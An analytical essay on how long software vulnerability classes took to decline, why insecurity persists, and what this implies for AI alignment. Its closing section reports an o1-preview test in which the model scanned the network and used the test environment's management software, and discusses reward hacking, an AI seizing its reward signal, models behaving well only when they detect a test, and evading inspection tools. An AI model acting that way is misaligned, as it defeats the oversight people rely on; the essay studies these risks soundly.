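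Total harm has probably not fallen. Two of the three counts of exploited flaws rose in 2026, and reported losses had grown for years before that. But it is too early to tell how the AI searches will affect harm. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so exploitation may still rise as CVEs have. If defenders are instead removing flaws that attackers would have used, exploited zero-days in thoroughly searched products such as Chrome and Firefox should become rarer over the next few years, even if CVE counts keep rising.

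## How long vulnerability classes take to decline

Some classes of vulnerability have almost disappeared, while others seem as common as ever. Format-string flaws, which let attackers take over C programs, caused a crisis in 2000 and were nearly gone by 2012. SQL injection was publicly described at about the same time, yet it still ranked second on MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses in 2025. Comparisons like this depend on which dates we choose, so it helps to set a rule for choosing them first.

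### Four dates for each class

1. The description date is the year in which somebody first explained in public how an attacker could exploit the mistake.
2. The remedy date is the year in which people first knew of a technique that prevents nearly all flaws of the class if developers use it throughout a new product. It can be earlier than the description, because people invented some remedies for other purposes.
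3. The default date is the year in which a major platform first gave developers the remedy without their having to ask for it. The platform must be one where the flaw was common, so bounds checks in ALGOL don't count as a default for operating systems written in C.
4. The decline date is the year by which the number of known flaws, or their density, had fallen by at least half in some defined group of products and stayed down until the end of the data.

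A falling share of reports doesn't show that a vulnerability class is declining, because the number of reports can still rise. In MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE*, buffer overflows fell from 19.5 percent of CVEs in 2001 to 7.8 percent in 2006, but their number rose from 279 to 541. Their share fell because reports of web flaws grew faster.

The fall also has to last, because a class can nearly disappear from the statistics for a year or two and then return. MITRE's count of command injection flaws dropped from 56 in 2002 to 8 in 2003, when its analysts left a fifth of all CVEs without a type. In 2005 the count was back up to 59.

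The table applies this rule to eight classes. The "Years to default" column counts from the first year when both the description and the remedy existed.

| Class | Description | Remedy | Default | Years to default | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows | 1972 | Early 1960s, bounds checks | About 2019, memory-safe languages in Android | 47 | By 2024 in Android |
| Use-after-free | 2007 | About 1960, garbage collection | About 2019, memory-safe languages in Android | 12 | By 2024 in Android |
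| SQL injection | 1998 | 1992, parameterized queries | About 2005, web frameworks | 7 | None documented |
| Cross-site scripting | 2000 | 1990s, escaping | 2008, Django | 8 | None documented |
| Format-string flaws | 1999 | 1970s, a fixed template | 2008, Ubuntu | 9 | By 2012 among all CVEs |
| Cross-site request forgery | 2001 | By 2004, secret tokens | 2007, Rails | 3 | None documented |
| Rowhammer | 2014 | 2014, random refreshes | Not yet | 12 so far | None documented |
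| Spectre | 2018 | None for all variants | Partial defenses only | – | None documented |

Several entries are debatable. Android's count combines all memory errors, so it doesn't prove that overflows and use-after-free each fell by half. The description date for use-after-free comes from a history of such flaws, *Memory Errors* (2012), by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues. A related error, in which a program follows an empty pointer, became public in 2001, but many people thought it could only cause a crash. In 2007 researchers showed that attackers could use such stray pointers to run code.

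### Format-string flaws

The C function `printf` prints text according to a template, called a format string. In `printf("You have %d messages", n)`, the function replaces the marker `%d` with the next value, n, written as a number. The function doesn't check how many values the programmer supplied. It reads one for each marker, and if there are too few, it uses whatever comes next on the stack.

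A programmer should print a user's name with `printf("%s", name)`, which inserts the name as text. The shorter `printf(name)` nearly always gives the same result, but it uses the name itself as the template. An attacker can enter a name full of markers like `%s` and make the program print parts of its memory. The marker `%n` is more dangerous because it takes an address from the stack and writes the number of characters printed so far to that address. An attacker who chooses the template carefully can often control both the number and the address, and so change almost any value in the program.

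*FormatGuard*, by Cowan, Barringer and colleagues, credits the discovery of format-string flaws to Tymm Twillman, who found one in the file server ProFTPD in September 1999. Few people paid attention until June 2000, when somebody published an attack on another file server, WU-FTPD. Attacks on many other programs followed. *Format String Problems*, in *24 Deadly Sins of Software Security*, dates one of the first mentions of these flaws to June 2000. According to *FormatGuard*, they soon overtook buffer overflows as the most common kind of flaw used to break into machines remotely.

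FormatGuard, the defense Cowan and colleagues developed, counted the values the programmer had supplied and stopped the program if the template required more. They ran it on their own machines from October 2000. It stopped six of the eight real attacks they tried, but not the one on WU-FTPD, which had its own version of `printf`. People also had to recompile every program they wanted to protect, and about 70 of some 500 software packages needed changes first. Cowan and colleagues had considered removing `%n` from the language, but too many existing programs used it.

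Searching the code for `printf(name)` was not enough either, because a program often passes the text through other functions first (Shankar, 2001, *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities*). In WU-FTPD, the faulty call and the function that finally used the template were in different files.

Defenses became routine when compilers and standard libraries included them. In *new default compiler flags*, Cook (2008) announced that Ubuntu's compiler would warn programmers about unsafe templates. Ubuntu's *CompilerFlags* dates this change to version 8.10, from October 2008. The same version turned on library checks that stop a program if `%n` appears in a template stored in writable memory, where an attacker's text would be. Programmers could also label their own printing functions so that the compiler checked calls to them, which dealt with much of the problem Shankar had described.

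Warnings don't help when developers overlook them. In *Please check build logs for format security warnings*, Zimmerman (2008) quotes an August 2008 message in which Cook reported that this had already left a program vulnerable. Cook hoped to turn the warning into an error in the next version of Ubuntu, six months later, so that the faulty program would not compile. Ubuntu did not make this change until version 13.04, in 2013.

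Other Linux distributions were more cautious. In *compiler hardening in Ubuntu and Debian* (2014), Cook, signing as kees, complains that he couldn't persuade Debian to build security protections into its compiler. Debian turned them on only when building its own packages, so an administrator who compiled a web server from source didn't get them.

MITRE's early figures show that the class was still active several years after its discovery.

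| Year | All CVEs | Format-string flaws | Cross-site request forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,432 | 46 | 0 |
| 2002 | 2,138 | 39 | 1 |
| 2003 | 1,190 | 32 | 0 |
| 2004 | 2,546 | 62 | 5 |
| 2005 | 4,559 | 76 | 8 |
| 2006 | 6,944 | 62 | 5 |

Between 2001 and 2006, format-string flaws fell from 3.2 to 0.9 percent of all CVEs, but their number rose. Van der Veen and colleagues followed CVEs into 2012 and found that the number had by then dropped to almost zero.

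Some of this drop could be due to less reporting, because the total number of published vulnerabilities also fell for several years after 2006. But less reporting can't explain all of it. If researchers had merely lost interest in C programs, ordinary stack and heap errors should have disappeared too. Van der Veen and colleagues found that those errors were still common, and that memory errors in general still made up almost 20 percent of vulnerabilities, about the same share as 15 years earlier.

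It is less clear how much of the decline was due to the new defaults. The count had already fallen in 2006, before Ubuntu changed its compiler, and developers had been removing the flaws by hand since 2000. The class has stayed small since. It doesn't appear in MITRE's Top 25 for 2025 or among the next 15 weaknesses, listed in *2025 “On the Cusp”* (2025). But attackers still exploited a format-string flaw in Fortinet's firewalls in 2024.

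### Cross-site request forgery

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attacker's web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Suppose a bank recognizes its customers by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and returns with every request to the bank. A customer logs in and then opens the attacker's page in another tab. The page contains a hidden form for transferring $500 to the attacker, and a script submits it to the bank. The browser adds the bank's cookie automatically, so the bank treats the request as the customer's. The attacker never sees the cookie and doesn't need the customer's password.

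The usual remedy is for the bank to put a secret random token in each form it sends to a customer and reject any request without the right token. Browsers don't let one site read another site's pages, so the attacker can't find out the token. The class got its name in 2001, and guides for PHP programmers recommended tokens by 2004. Rails added them to new applications by default in 2007, and Django did so in 2010.

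Browsers later added a defense for sites that don't use tokens. From 2016, a setting called SameSite let a site tell Chrome not to send a cookie with requests that come from other sites. In February 2020 Google began making a version of this setting the default. It paused the change in April, early in the pandemic, to avoid breaking essential websites, and resumed it in July. Under the new default, Chrome leaves out the bank's cookie when another site submits the form, so the bank treats the request as coming from someone who isn't logged in.

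Chrome still sends the cookie when someone follows an ordinary link to the bank, because customers would otherwise appear logged out whenever they arrived from another site. A site therefore remains vulnerable if a simple link can change its data. It also remains vulnerable if an attacker controls another part of the same site, such as a neighboring subdomain. Google also made a temporary exception for very new cookies because some login systems needed it. Firefox and Safari did not adopt the same default at the time.

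CVE counts for cross-site request forgery (CSRF) show no decline. MITRE recorded only 19 CSRF flaws from 2001 to 2006, but it warned that the true number was probably far greater. Security consultants regularly found the flaw in their clients' websites, while independent researchers seemed not to be looking for it, and MITRE predicted a significant increase once they started. It reports 1,301 CVEs linked to CSRF in the data for its 2024 ranking and 1,750 in the data for 2025, which put CSRF third among all weaknesses.

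These figures are a poor measure of the danger. A researcher can report a missing token even if the browser would now block most attacks, because Chrome's default is only a mitigation. None of the CSRF flaws in the 2025 data were on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. MITRE (2025) suggests some general reasons why a weakness may be reported often but rarely appear on that list, including that scanning tools find some weaknesses easily and that attackers prefer flaws that let them do more, such as run code. Defenders may also fail to notice CSRF attacks, since a forged request looks much like a genuine one.

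The best evidence that CSRF has declined predates Chrome's change. OWASP dropped it from its top ten in 2017 because many frameworks included defenses and testers had found the flaw in only about 5 percent of applications. CSRF has probably become less common in professionally developed websites, but without a comparable earlier figure we can't tell whether it fell by half. Chrome's default presumably reduced the danger further.

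### Where the delay falls

Seven of the eight classes had an adequate remedy no more than three years after their first public description, and in five cases the remedy came before the description. Platforms usually took much longer to make the remedy their default. For the six classes where this has happened, the wait ranged from 3 to 47 years, with a median of 8.5. The wait was by far the longest for buffer overflows, and it would be nearly 60 years if we counted from Hoare's ALGOL compiler.

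This supports the idea that computer security has mainly been slow to apply remedies rather than to find them. For memory errors, however, the result depends on what counts as an "adequate" remedy. If it must prevent both kinds of error and be fast enough for kernels and browsers, which rules out garbage collection, a better date is 2015, when Rust had its first stable release. With that date, the remedy for buffer overflows took 43 years to find and only about four more to become a default, which reverses the conclusion. For use-after-free, it took eight years to find and about four more to become a default.

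The evidence is clearer for format-string flaws and web injection, because using a fixed template or a parameterized query has little effect on a program's speed. Both remedies were available all along, but they took seven to nine years to become the default.

For web flaws, though, the longest delay has come after safe behavior became the default. Frameworks began to build safe SQL queries about 21 years ago and to escape page output 18 years ago, but neither SQL injection nor cross-site scripting has been shown to have fallen by half. Format-string flaws were nearly gone within four years of Ubuntu changing its compiler defaults. One difference is that a compiler checks old code whenever somebody recompiles it, while a framework protects only the applications built with it.

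The wait also depends on which platforms count. The table dates the CSRF default to 2007, when Rails adopted tokens, because framework defaults also count for SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Counting only a browser-wide default would raise the CSRF wait from 3 years to 16.

### Few classes and flexible boundaries

Eight classes are too few for a reliable average, and they aren't all independent. Buffer overflows and use-after-free have the same default and decline dates because Android's move to memory-safe languages accounts for both.

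Format-string flaws took at most 13 years from description to decline, use-after-free 17 and buffer overflows 52, so the median is 17 years. That median is misleading because it leaves out SQL injection, cross-site scripting and CSRF, which have each gone at least 25 years without a documented decline. Of the five classes described by 2001, only format-string flaws are known to have fallen by half within 25 years.

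The definition of a decline is also generous, since a decline in one group of products is enough. Buffer overflows count as declining because of Android's progress, even though they are still common in other C and C++ software. If the definition required a decline across all published software, format-string flaws would be the only class in the table to meet it.

Even that success is clearly visible only if format-string flaws are counted as their own class. Van der Veen and colleagues count them as one type of memory error. A table with a single row for memory errors would hardly show the near-disappearance of format-string flaws, because they were always a small part of the total. In 2001 MITRE recorded six times as many buffer overflows as format-string flaws. Van der Veen and colleagues concluded in 2012 that memory errors were still a serious threat, partly because 63 percent of the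 exploits in the criminal attack kits they examined relied on them. They also saw no sign that memory errors' share of all vulnerabilities would soon change.

Choosing different classes could also lead to a different conclusion. PHP remote file inclusion, in which an attacker gets a website to load and run a program from another server, rose from one CVE in 2001 to 913 in 2006. MITRE noted at the time that the right server settings were often enough to prevent it. In 2025 the broader weakness that includes it ranked 28th, so it may be another example of a fairly quick decline, but the rank alone isn't enough to confirm that.

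## Why insecurity lasts: difficulty, adversaries or old code

Platforms took a median of 8.5 years to adopt a default remedy for the six classes of vulnerability that now have one, and some of these classes are still common. Insecurity may last because secure software is too hard to write, because attackers adapt to every defense, or because the industry is stuck with old code and has little reason to replace it. These explanations imply different patterns, so comparing the cases can partly distinguish them.

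### Intrinsic difficulty

The mathematical argument for difficulty begins with Rice's theorem. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program's output has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Similar reasoning shows that no checker can always tell whether a program will ever overflow a buffer. Suppose one could. For any program P and an input for it, we could write a new program that runs P on that input inside a safe simulator, where nothing can overflow, and then overflows a buffer on purpose. The new program overflows exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

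Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite Spring and Illari, who concluded from such results that undiscovered vulnerabilities are probably "essentially unlimited in practice". This doesn't follow from the theorem, which isn't about how many flaws a particular program has. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes can't decide. The Rust compiler works roughly this way, since it rejects any program it can't show follows its rules, including some that are safe. Rice noted that "special methods for particular functions" would exist. Programmers need a way to write programs that a tool can check, which is easier to provide than a method that works for every program.

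A better argument for difficulty is that complexity grows faster than the number of features. A product with 10 features has 45 pairs that might interact badly, while one with 100 has 4,950. The 15-year-old flaw in Firefox's `<legend>` element, for example, depended on rare conditions in distant parts of the browser. Customers want more features, so products keep growing. If difficulty is the main reason for insecurity, we would expect careful programmers to keep writing the same flaws in new code, whatever language or interface they use.

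### Adversaries who adapt

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts ordinary engineering, where errors are random, with security, where an opponent chooses the most harmful error at the worst moment. In one example, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its central computer was busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card for the machine to check. But nothing connected the PIN to the account number. A criminal changed the account number on his own card to a stranger's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the stranger's money. Random wear on the magnetic strip would almost never turn one valid account number into another.

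Such a flaw can go unnoticed for years even in a very short program. In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in which two people, Alice and Bob, prove their identities by exchanging secret random numbers. Its core is three messages long, but it was 1995 before Gavin Lowe showed how a dishonest third person, Charlie, could use it to impersonate Alice.

1. Alice starts a conversation with Charlie by sending him her name and a random number, encrypted so that only he can read them. He encrypts them again for Bob and sends them on.
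2. Bob thinks Alice has contacted him. He replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Charlie can't read this reply, so he forwards it to her.
3. Alice assumes the reply is from Charlie. She decrypts it and sends Bob's number back, encrypted for Charlie.
4. Charlie now knows Bob's number and sends it to Bob, who takes this as proof that he is talking to Alice.

If Bob's reply had included his name, Alice would have noticed that something was wrong. It took 17 years for anyone to publish this attack.

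Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) uses a made-up example to show why attackers have an advantage in large programs. Suppose Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 and 10 percent, which would require 100 million hours.) The defender tests for 10,000 times as long but has only a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug.

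We can write this as a formula. Let N be the number of bugs and M the average time needed to find each one. If the defender searches for D hours and fixes everything he finds, an attacker who then searches for A hours, where A is much less than M, will find about this many bugs:

(N × A / M) × e^(−D/M)

The attacker's advantage depends on N being large and D being small compared with M. Anderson points out that one new compiler might reduce N by removing all the stack overflows. Faster searching would instead increase D relative to M. If AI let both sides search a thousand times as fast, the defender would do the equivalent of 10 billion hours of testing and miss only about 45 of the million bugs. The attacker would then find a bug about once in 22 years, instead of once a year. An equal improvement in searching can therefore favor the defender, as Mozilla expects. However, the example assumes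 that all bugs are equally hard to find, that nobody adds new ones, and that the defender can fix almost a million bugs before the attacker begins.

If adaptation is the main reason for insecurity, mitigations should become less effective over time, and attackers should move to the next weakest target.

### Old code and weak incentives

Anderson thought bad incentives caused at least as much insecurity as technical problems did. In a survey of cash-machine fraud, he had found that fraud depended on who was liable. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud, while American banks had much less and spent less on security. The countries may have differed in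 other ways too, but the comparison is a good example of how liability can affect security.

Software makers often don't bear the loss when their products fail, and buyers can't easily punish them because buyers can't see how secure a product is. Anderson explains the effect with George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers realize that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000. A clinic buying software for patient records has the same problem. A vendor who spends an extra year making the software secure has to recover that expense from customers who can't see the difference.

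Makers also benefit from releasing products early. A platform with many users attracts developers, whose programs attract more users, so the company that grows first may keep most of the market. It is therefore rational to release a product quickly, repair it later, and leave out protections that would make it harder to write programs for.

The success of Unix and C over Multics partly fits this explanation. Unix could run on cheap computers from many manufacturers, while Multics needed special hardware. Once programmers had written a lot of software in C, switching to another language became expensive. But few buyers in the 1970s had to worry about remote attackers, so Unix may have been a sensible choice even for those who understood the difference in security.

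If old code and weak incentives are the main problem, a class of vulnerability should decline quickly wherever new code uses the remedy by default.

### What the cases rule out

Android is the best evidence that difficulty alone doesn't keep memory errors common. Google kept expanding a complex product that attackers had strong reasons to target, yet memory errors fell sharply once it wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages. Other flaws became more common, so difficulty may still explain mistakes that a compiler can't detect, such as forgotten permission checks.

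Google's web applications are also complex and attractive to attackers, yet Google reports that injection flaws became rare once its programmers used safer interfaces. The incentive explanation is harder to reconcile with the rest of the web, where SQL injection has no documented decline even though popular frameworks prevent it by default. Perhaps the flaws are mostly in WordPress plugins and small vendors' products that don't use those defaults, but testing this would require separate counts of flaws in code with and without safe defaults.

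The phrase "old code" is also somewhat misleading when most flaws are in new or recently changed code, as they were in Android. Old code helps a class of vulnerability persist partly by shaping new code, since the easiest way to extend a C++ program is to write more C++. Writing new code in a safer language can therefore help a great deal even if most of the old code stays.

The failure of Rowhammer defenses fits the adversary explanation better. Manufacturers designed the protections in DDR4 and DDR5 for new chips, so old code did not cause the failure. Researchers studied each version until they found a way around it. But incentives probably affected which defense the manufacturers chose. They mostly chose a less secure method over random refreshes, and ordinary buyers couldn't check the claim that DDR4 was free of Rowhammer.

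Attackers also found ways around the protections added to C. They have had less success when developers removed the mistake itself, as Mozilla did by freezing prototypes in Firefox. Attackers can still choose another target, which may be why business products made up a record share of zero-days in 2025. So attackers' adaptation is a good explanation for why mitigations fail and attacks move to other products, but a weaker one for why a class of vulnerability survives after a remedy exists.

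Bugs also last where there is no sign of an attacker. Yang and colleagues found hundreds of bugs in C compilers, although criminals rarely have a reason to look for them there. seL4 is an even clearer case because it was new code, written by experts who intended to verify it, and testing and verification still found about 18 defects per 1,000 lines of C. Neither old code nor attackers can explain those defects, though many may not have been exploitable. The proofs made secure code possible, but at far greater expense than most companies would accept.

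Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, used the dates of security fixes to test two predictions. If flaws were becoming scarce, developers should have fixed fewer of them over time. If attackers and defenders were in an arms race, the gaps between fixes might follow a power law, a mathematical pattern other researchers had found in the gaps between fatal attacks on coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Neuhaus and Plattner examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's products, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat. They found no good evidence for either prediction. Mozilla's fix rate appeared to fall by 93 percent, but probably because its developers had moved to a different code repository.

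This is only weak evidence against the adversary explanation. The date of a fix depends on when programmers work and researchers report flaws, as well as on what attackers do. A steady number of fixes also doesn't show that the original flaws are inexhaustible, because developers may keep adding new ones.

Slow adoption best explains why SQL injection has lasted, because parameterized queries were available before the attack became public and took little extra effort. It only partly explains why memory errors have lasted, because kernel and browser developers had no complete remedy that was fast enough until Rust arrived.

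### The Cyber Resilience Act

If weak incentives delay known remedies, holding manufacturers responsible should make vulnerabilities decline faster. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will test this on a large scale, since it covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from industrial equipment to baby monitors and apps. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026) gives the Act's main dates.

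| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The EU publishes the Act |
| June 11, 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products take effect |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must begin to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | The main security requirements take effect |

So far, manufacturers mainly have to report problems. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available. The EU's reporting website opened on the day these duties began, but companies still have to enter each report by hand. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026), the duty applies only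 if there is reliable evidence of exploitation, so a company that finds an SQL injection flaw in its own product doesn't have to report it without such evidence.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to design products securely, ship them with secure settings, and deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifespan if that is shorter. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes that small companies are not exempt. National authorities will enforce the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Unlike in the bank example, a manufacturer will answer to a regulator instead of automatically bearing its customers' losses.

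Researchers could use the Act's exemptions to help measure its effect. The Act doesn't cover open-source software that nobody makes money from, or software that customers use only through a browser. If incentives are a large part of the problem, SQL injection and other flaws that are easy to fix should decline faster in covered products than in exempt ones. Spectre should decline less, because it has no complete fix. The comparison won't be perfect, since exempt products differ in other ways and many companies sell both kinds.

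It will also take years to see a result. Except for its reporting duties, the Act applies to products that were on the market before December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Mandatory reporting may increase the number of known exploited flaws even if attacks don't become more common.

The Act also requires companies to assess their products and add the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. The mark could help buyers recognize secure products, but Anderson criticized an earlier certification scheme, the Common Criteria, because vendors chose and paid the evaluators and so had a reason to look for the most lenient one. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes a harsher claim, that products approved by some badly run schemes were less secure than products chosen at random. If the CE mark is as unreliable, buyers still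 won't be able to tell which products are secure, and manufacturers will have little reason to do more than the regulator checks.

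## What the record implies for AI alignment

The argument that aligning AI could take as long as securing software has three premises.

1. An aligned AI system has to keep doing what people intend even when something is searching for the situations in which it fails.
2. Software under that kind of search stayed insecure for decades, although people worked hard to secure it and often knew a remedy.
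3. The causes of that delay also apply to AI.

If all three premises are true, alignment may take decades too. The second is broadly right, though it fits SQL injection better than it fits Android since 2019. Most of the disagreement is about the other two.

### The case for a security mindset

*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) uses a toy ant farm to illustrate how security professionals think. Instead of ants, the box contained a card on which the buyer wrote the address where the company should mail them. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

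Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this way of thinking to AI in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In this fictional dialogue, Coral, a security professional, explains her work to a philanthropist. She starts with the familiar point that an attacker can find inputs too rare to turn up by chance.

Coral adds that the essential part of an adversary is optimization rather than intelligence. Optimization here means any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes, and such a process can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if nobody wishes them harm. Yudkowsky thinks the lesson applies to AI because developers create AI models by optimization and often want the finished models to optimize something too.

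The dialogue also distinguishes "ordinary paranoia" from a deeper skill. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will steal the password file, so he encrypts it and hides the key. But the computer can still decrypt the file, and an attacker may trick it into doing so. Hiding seven keys in seven places barely helps, because a flaw that reveals two of them will probably reveal the rest. The deeper solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can check against but can't turn back into the password. This makes the system safer even if someone reads the file. In the terms used for software flaws, hiding the keys is a mitigation, while hashing removes the need to store secret passwords.

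Yudkowsky wants the same kind of design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. When someone told him that an AGI was unlikely to improve itself very quickly, he answered that its safety shouldn't depend on that guess. He said the system could measure its own improvement and pause after a set amount until a programmer had checked it.

In *Security Mindset* (2022), a security professional writing as elspood describes testing one organization's website every year and reporting the same cross-site scripting flaw each time. The organization kept adding filters for the latest attack instead of escaping the output correctly. Even so, elspood thinks lists of known attacks are worth making, because the industry needed many examples before it understood the right fix. Alignment researchers may not get many examples if an early failure is catastrophic.

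elspood later spent years looking for ways to stop programmers from introducing whole classes of flaw, and found practical ones for roughly 80 percent of web vulnerabilities. Many worked by taking dangerous functions away from programmers, which AI researchers might not accept. The best predictor of an organization's defect rate was how much its leaders rewarded security. One company threatened to fire any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it.

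The essay concludes that software security is probably several orders of magnitude easier than alignment, and that people haven't managed even that. This judgment is based on experience rather than measurement. In the comments, elspood writes that the two problems differ in many ways and that alignment might be solved before software security. So elspood thinks the lessons of software security carry over to alignment, but doesn't assume that alignment will take at least as long to solve.

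### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that machine learning is too different from computer security for intuitions about security to carry over to it. Researchers can swap neighboring layers of some neural networks with little loss of performance, or add together the changes from separate training runs. They can double a model's size and it usually still works. By contrast, swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense and may create a security hole.

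Pope's main objection is that nobody is attacking the training process. A security product that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers learn to use the remaining 1 percent. By contrast, a training method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time would be close to a full solution, because the mathematics of training doesn't change in response to the method.

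Pope accepts that users attack finished models, but points out that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself. People aren't perfectly robust either. Torture or starvation could probably make even a very moral person act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Moral people try to stay out of such situations, and an AI could likewise avoid inputs that might corrupt it. Pope expects this to be far easier than making an AI immune to every attack.

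Pope acknowledges that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary. The goal should therefore be to avoid creating one, rather than to build defenses that could hold against it. Yudkowsky has the same goal, but he and Pope disagree about how hard it is to achieve.

### Replies to Pope

The examples about layers and model size show that neural networks tolerate changes that nobody designed to cause harm. But adversarial examples work even on networks that cope well with random noise. Greater ability doesn't necessarily protect a system from attack either. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human.

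The same article gives a reason to doubt that training is free of adversaries. Developers often train a model using a second one, called a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate each answer. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, training will tend to find them, because it strengthens whatever scores well. Training is a simple mathematical procedure with no intentions, but in effect it searches for flaws in the developers' own reward model, as an attacker would.

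This danger depends on the training method. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* rates it high when a model learns from a reward model, and low to medium when it imitates human examples, because those give it little to exploit. The ratings are subjective, but they suggest that Pope's objection is stronger for some methods than for others. But a model trained only by imitation tends to stop improving at about human ability.

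An older thought experiment makes a similar point about finished systems. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* stresses that AIXI would then be doing exactly what its definition requires, rather than malfunctioning. AIXI can't run on a real computer, and Pope doubts that training usually produces a system whose goal is to maximize its reward. The example therefore shows what could go wrong with a reward-maximizing system, but doesn't show how likely developers are to build one.

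Williams-King and colleagues describe a more concrete case from OpenAI's tests of its model o1-preview. The model was supposed to break into a test server and retrieve a secret text, but the server failed to start. The model then scanned the network, found the software that managed the test environment, and used it to start the server. No user had tricked it into leaving the intended task. The behavior was harmless and arguably resourceful, but the testers had not planned for it.

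Whether Pope's figure of 99 percent is good enough also depends on how often developers use the method and how much harm a failure does. If each training run independently has a 99 percent chance of producing good values, the chance that 100 runs all succeed is only 37 percent. A 99 percent success rate would be excellent if people could detect and discard the failures, but poor if a single failure could do irreversible harm.

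Neither side has direct evidence about AI systems much more capable than people. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on parables and analogies in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett and his colleagues have a stake in the dispute, since critics say their work will destroy the world. Still, the complaint is fair against anyone who treats the history of software as proof, and Pope's comparison with raising children is also an analogy.

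### Differences that change the forecast

How well the security record applies to alignment depends on who the adversary is. If only outsiders attack, the record is a good guide to jailbreaks and prompt injection but a poor one to whether training gives a model good values. Instilling good values could then be easier than securing software. If the model itself works against its developers, alignment is harder than security, because ordinary software doesn't try to pass its own tests. Malware is the closest precedent. Williams-King and colleagues note that malicious programs often check for signs of an analyst's virtual machine, such as a small hard drive, and behave innocently if they find them. A misaligned model could similarly behave well whenever it recognized a test.

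Better inspection tools may not solve this. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that if a tool detects only some kinds of harmful reasoning, an adversarial system will use the kinds it misses. It also argues that making such a system more powerful strengthens its harmful parts along with its useful ones. Both arguments assume the system has adversarial parts, and Pope hopes to prevent systems from having them.

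Failures are easier to repair in today's AI models than in other software. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, while a flaw in a supermarket's refrigeration controller may stay there for years. But the company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and the advantage disappears if a powerful system can prevent its own correction. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* claims that failure on the first really dangerous try would be fatal. In that case, developers couldn't release a product and patch it later, which is the method software makers have relied on most.

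Software engineers have sometimes worked under similar conditions. According to figures cited by Williams-King and colleagues, NASA spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line application and reduced its defects to 0.01 per 1,000 lines, or about four in the whole program. The average professional program has 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines. Most software is therefore much worse than it has to be, because its makers decided that higher quality wasn't worth the expense. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* who had worked as a consultant says many companies likewise accept fraud as a small, predictable loss. To the extent that such decisions explain insecure software, the record makes security look harder than it is, though that doesn't mean AI companies will spend what NASA did.

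The lack of a specification makes alignment harder. In the MIRI dialogue, Coral suggests replacing "nobody can guess the password" with factual claims that people can check, such as that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (about 10^15 equally likely possibilities) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. If both are true, the chance of guessing a given password is below 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky would like to make similar statements about which behaviors training can produce, but he admits that his own attempt still falls short. Without such statements, people can't prove that a model is aligned. Pope would reply that parents raise decent children without a specification. Training a model without one may also give good results, but it can't guarantee them.

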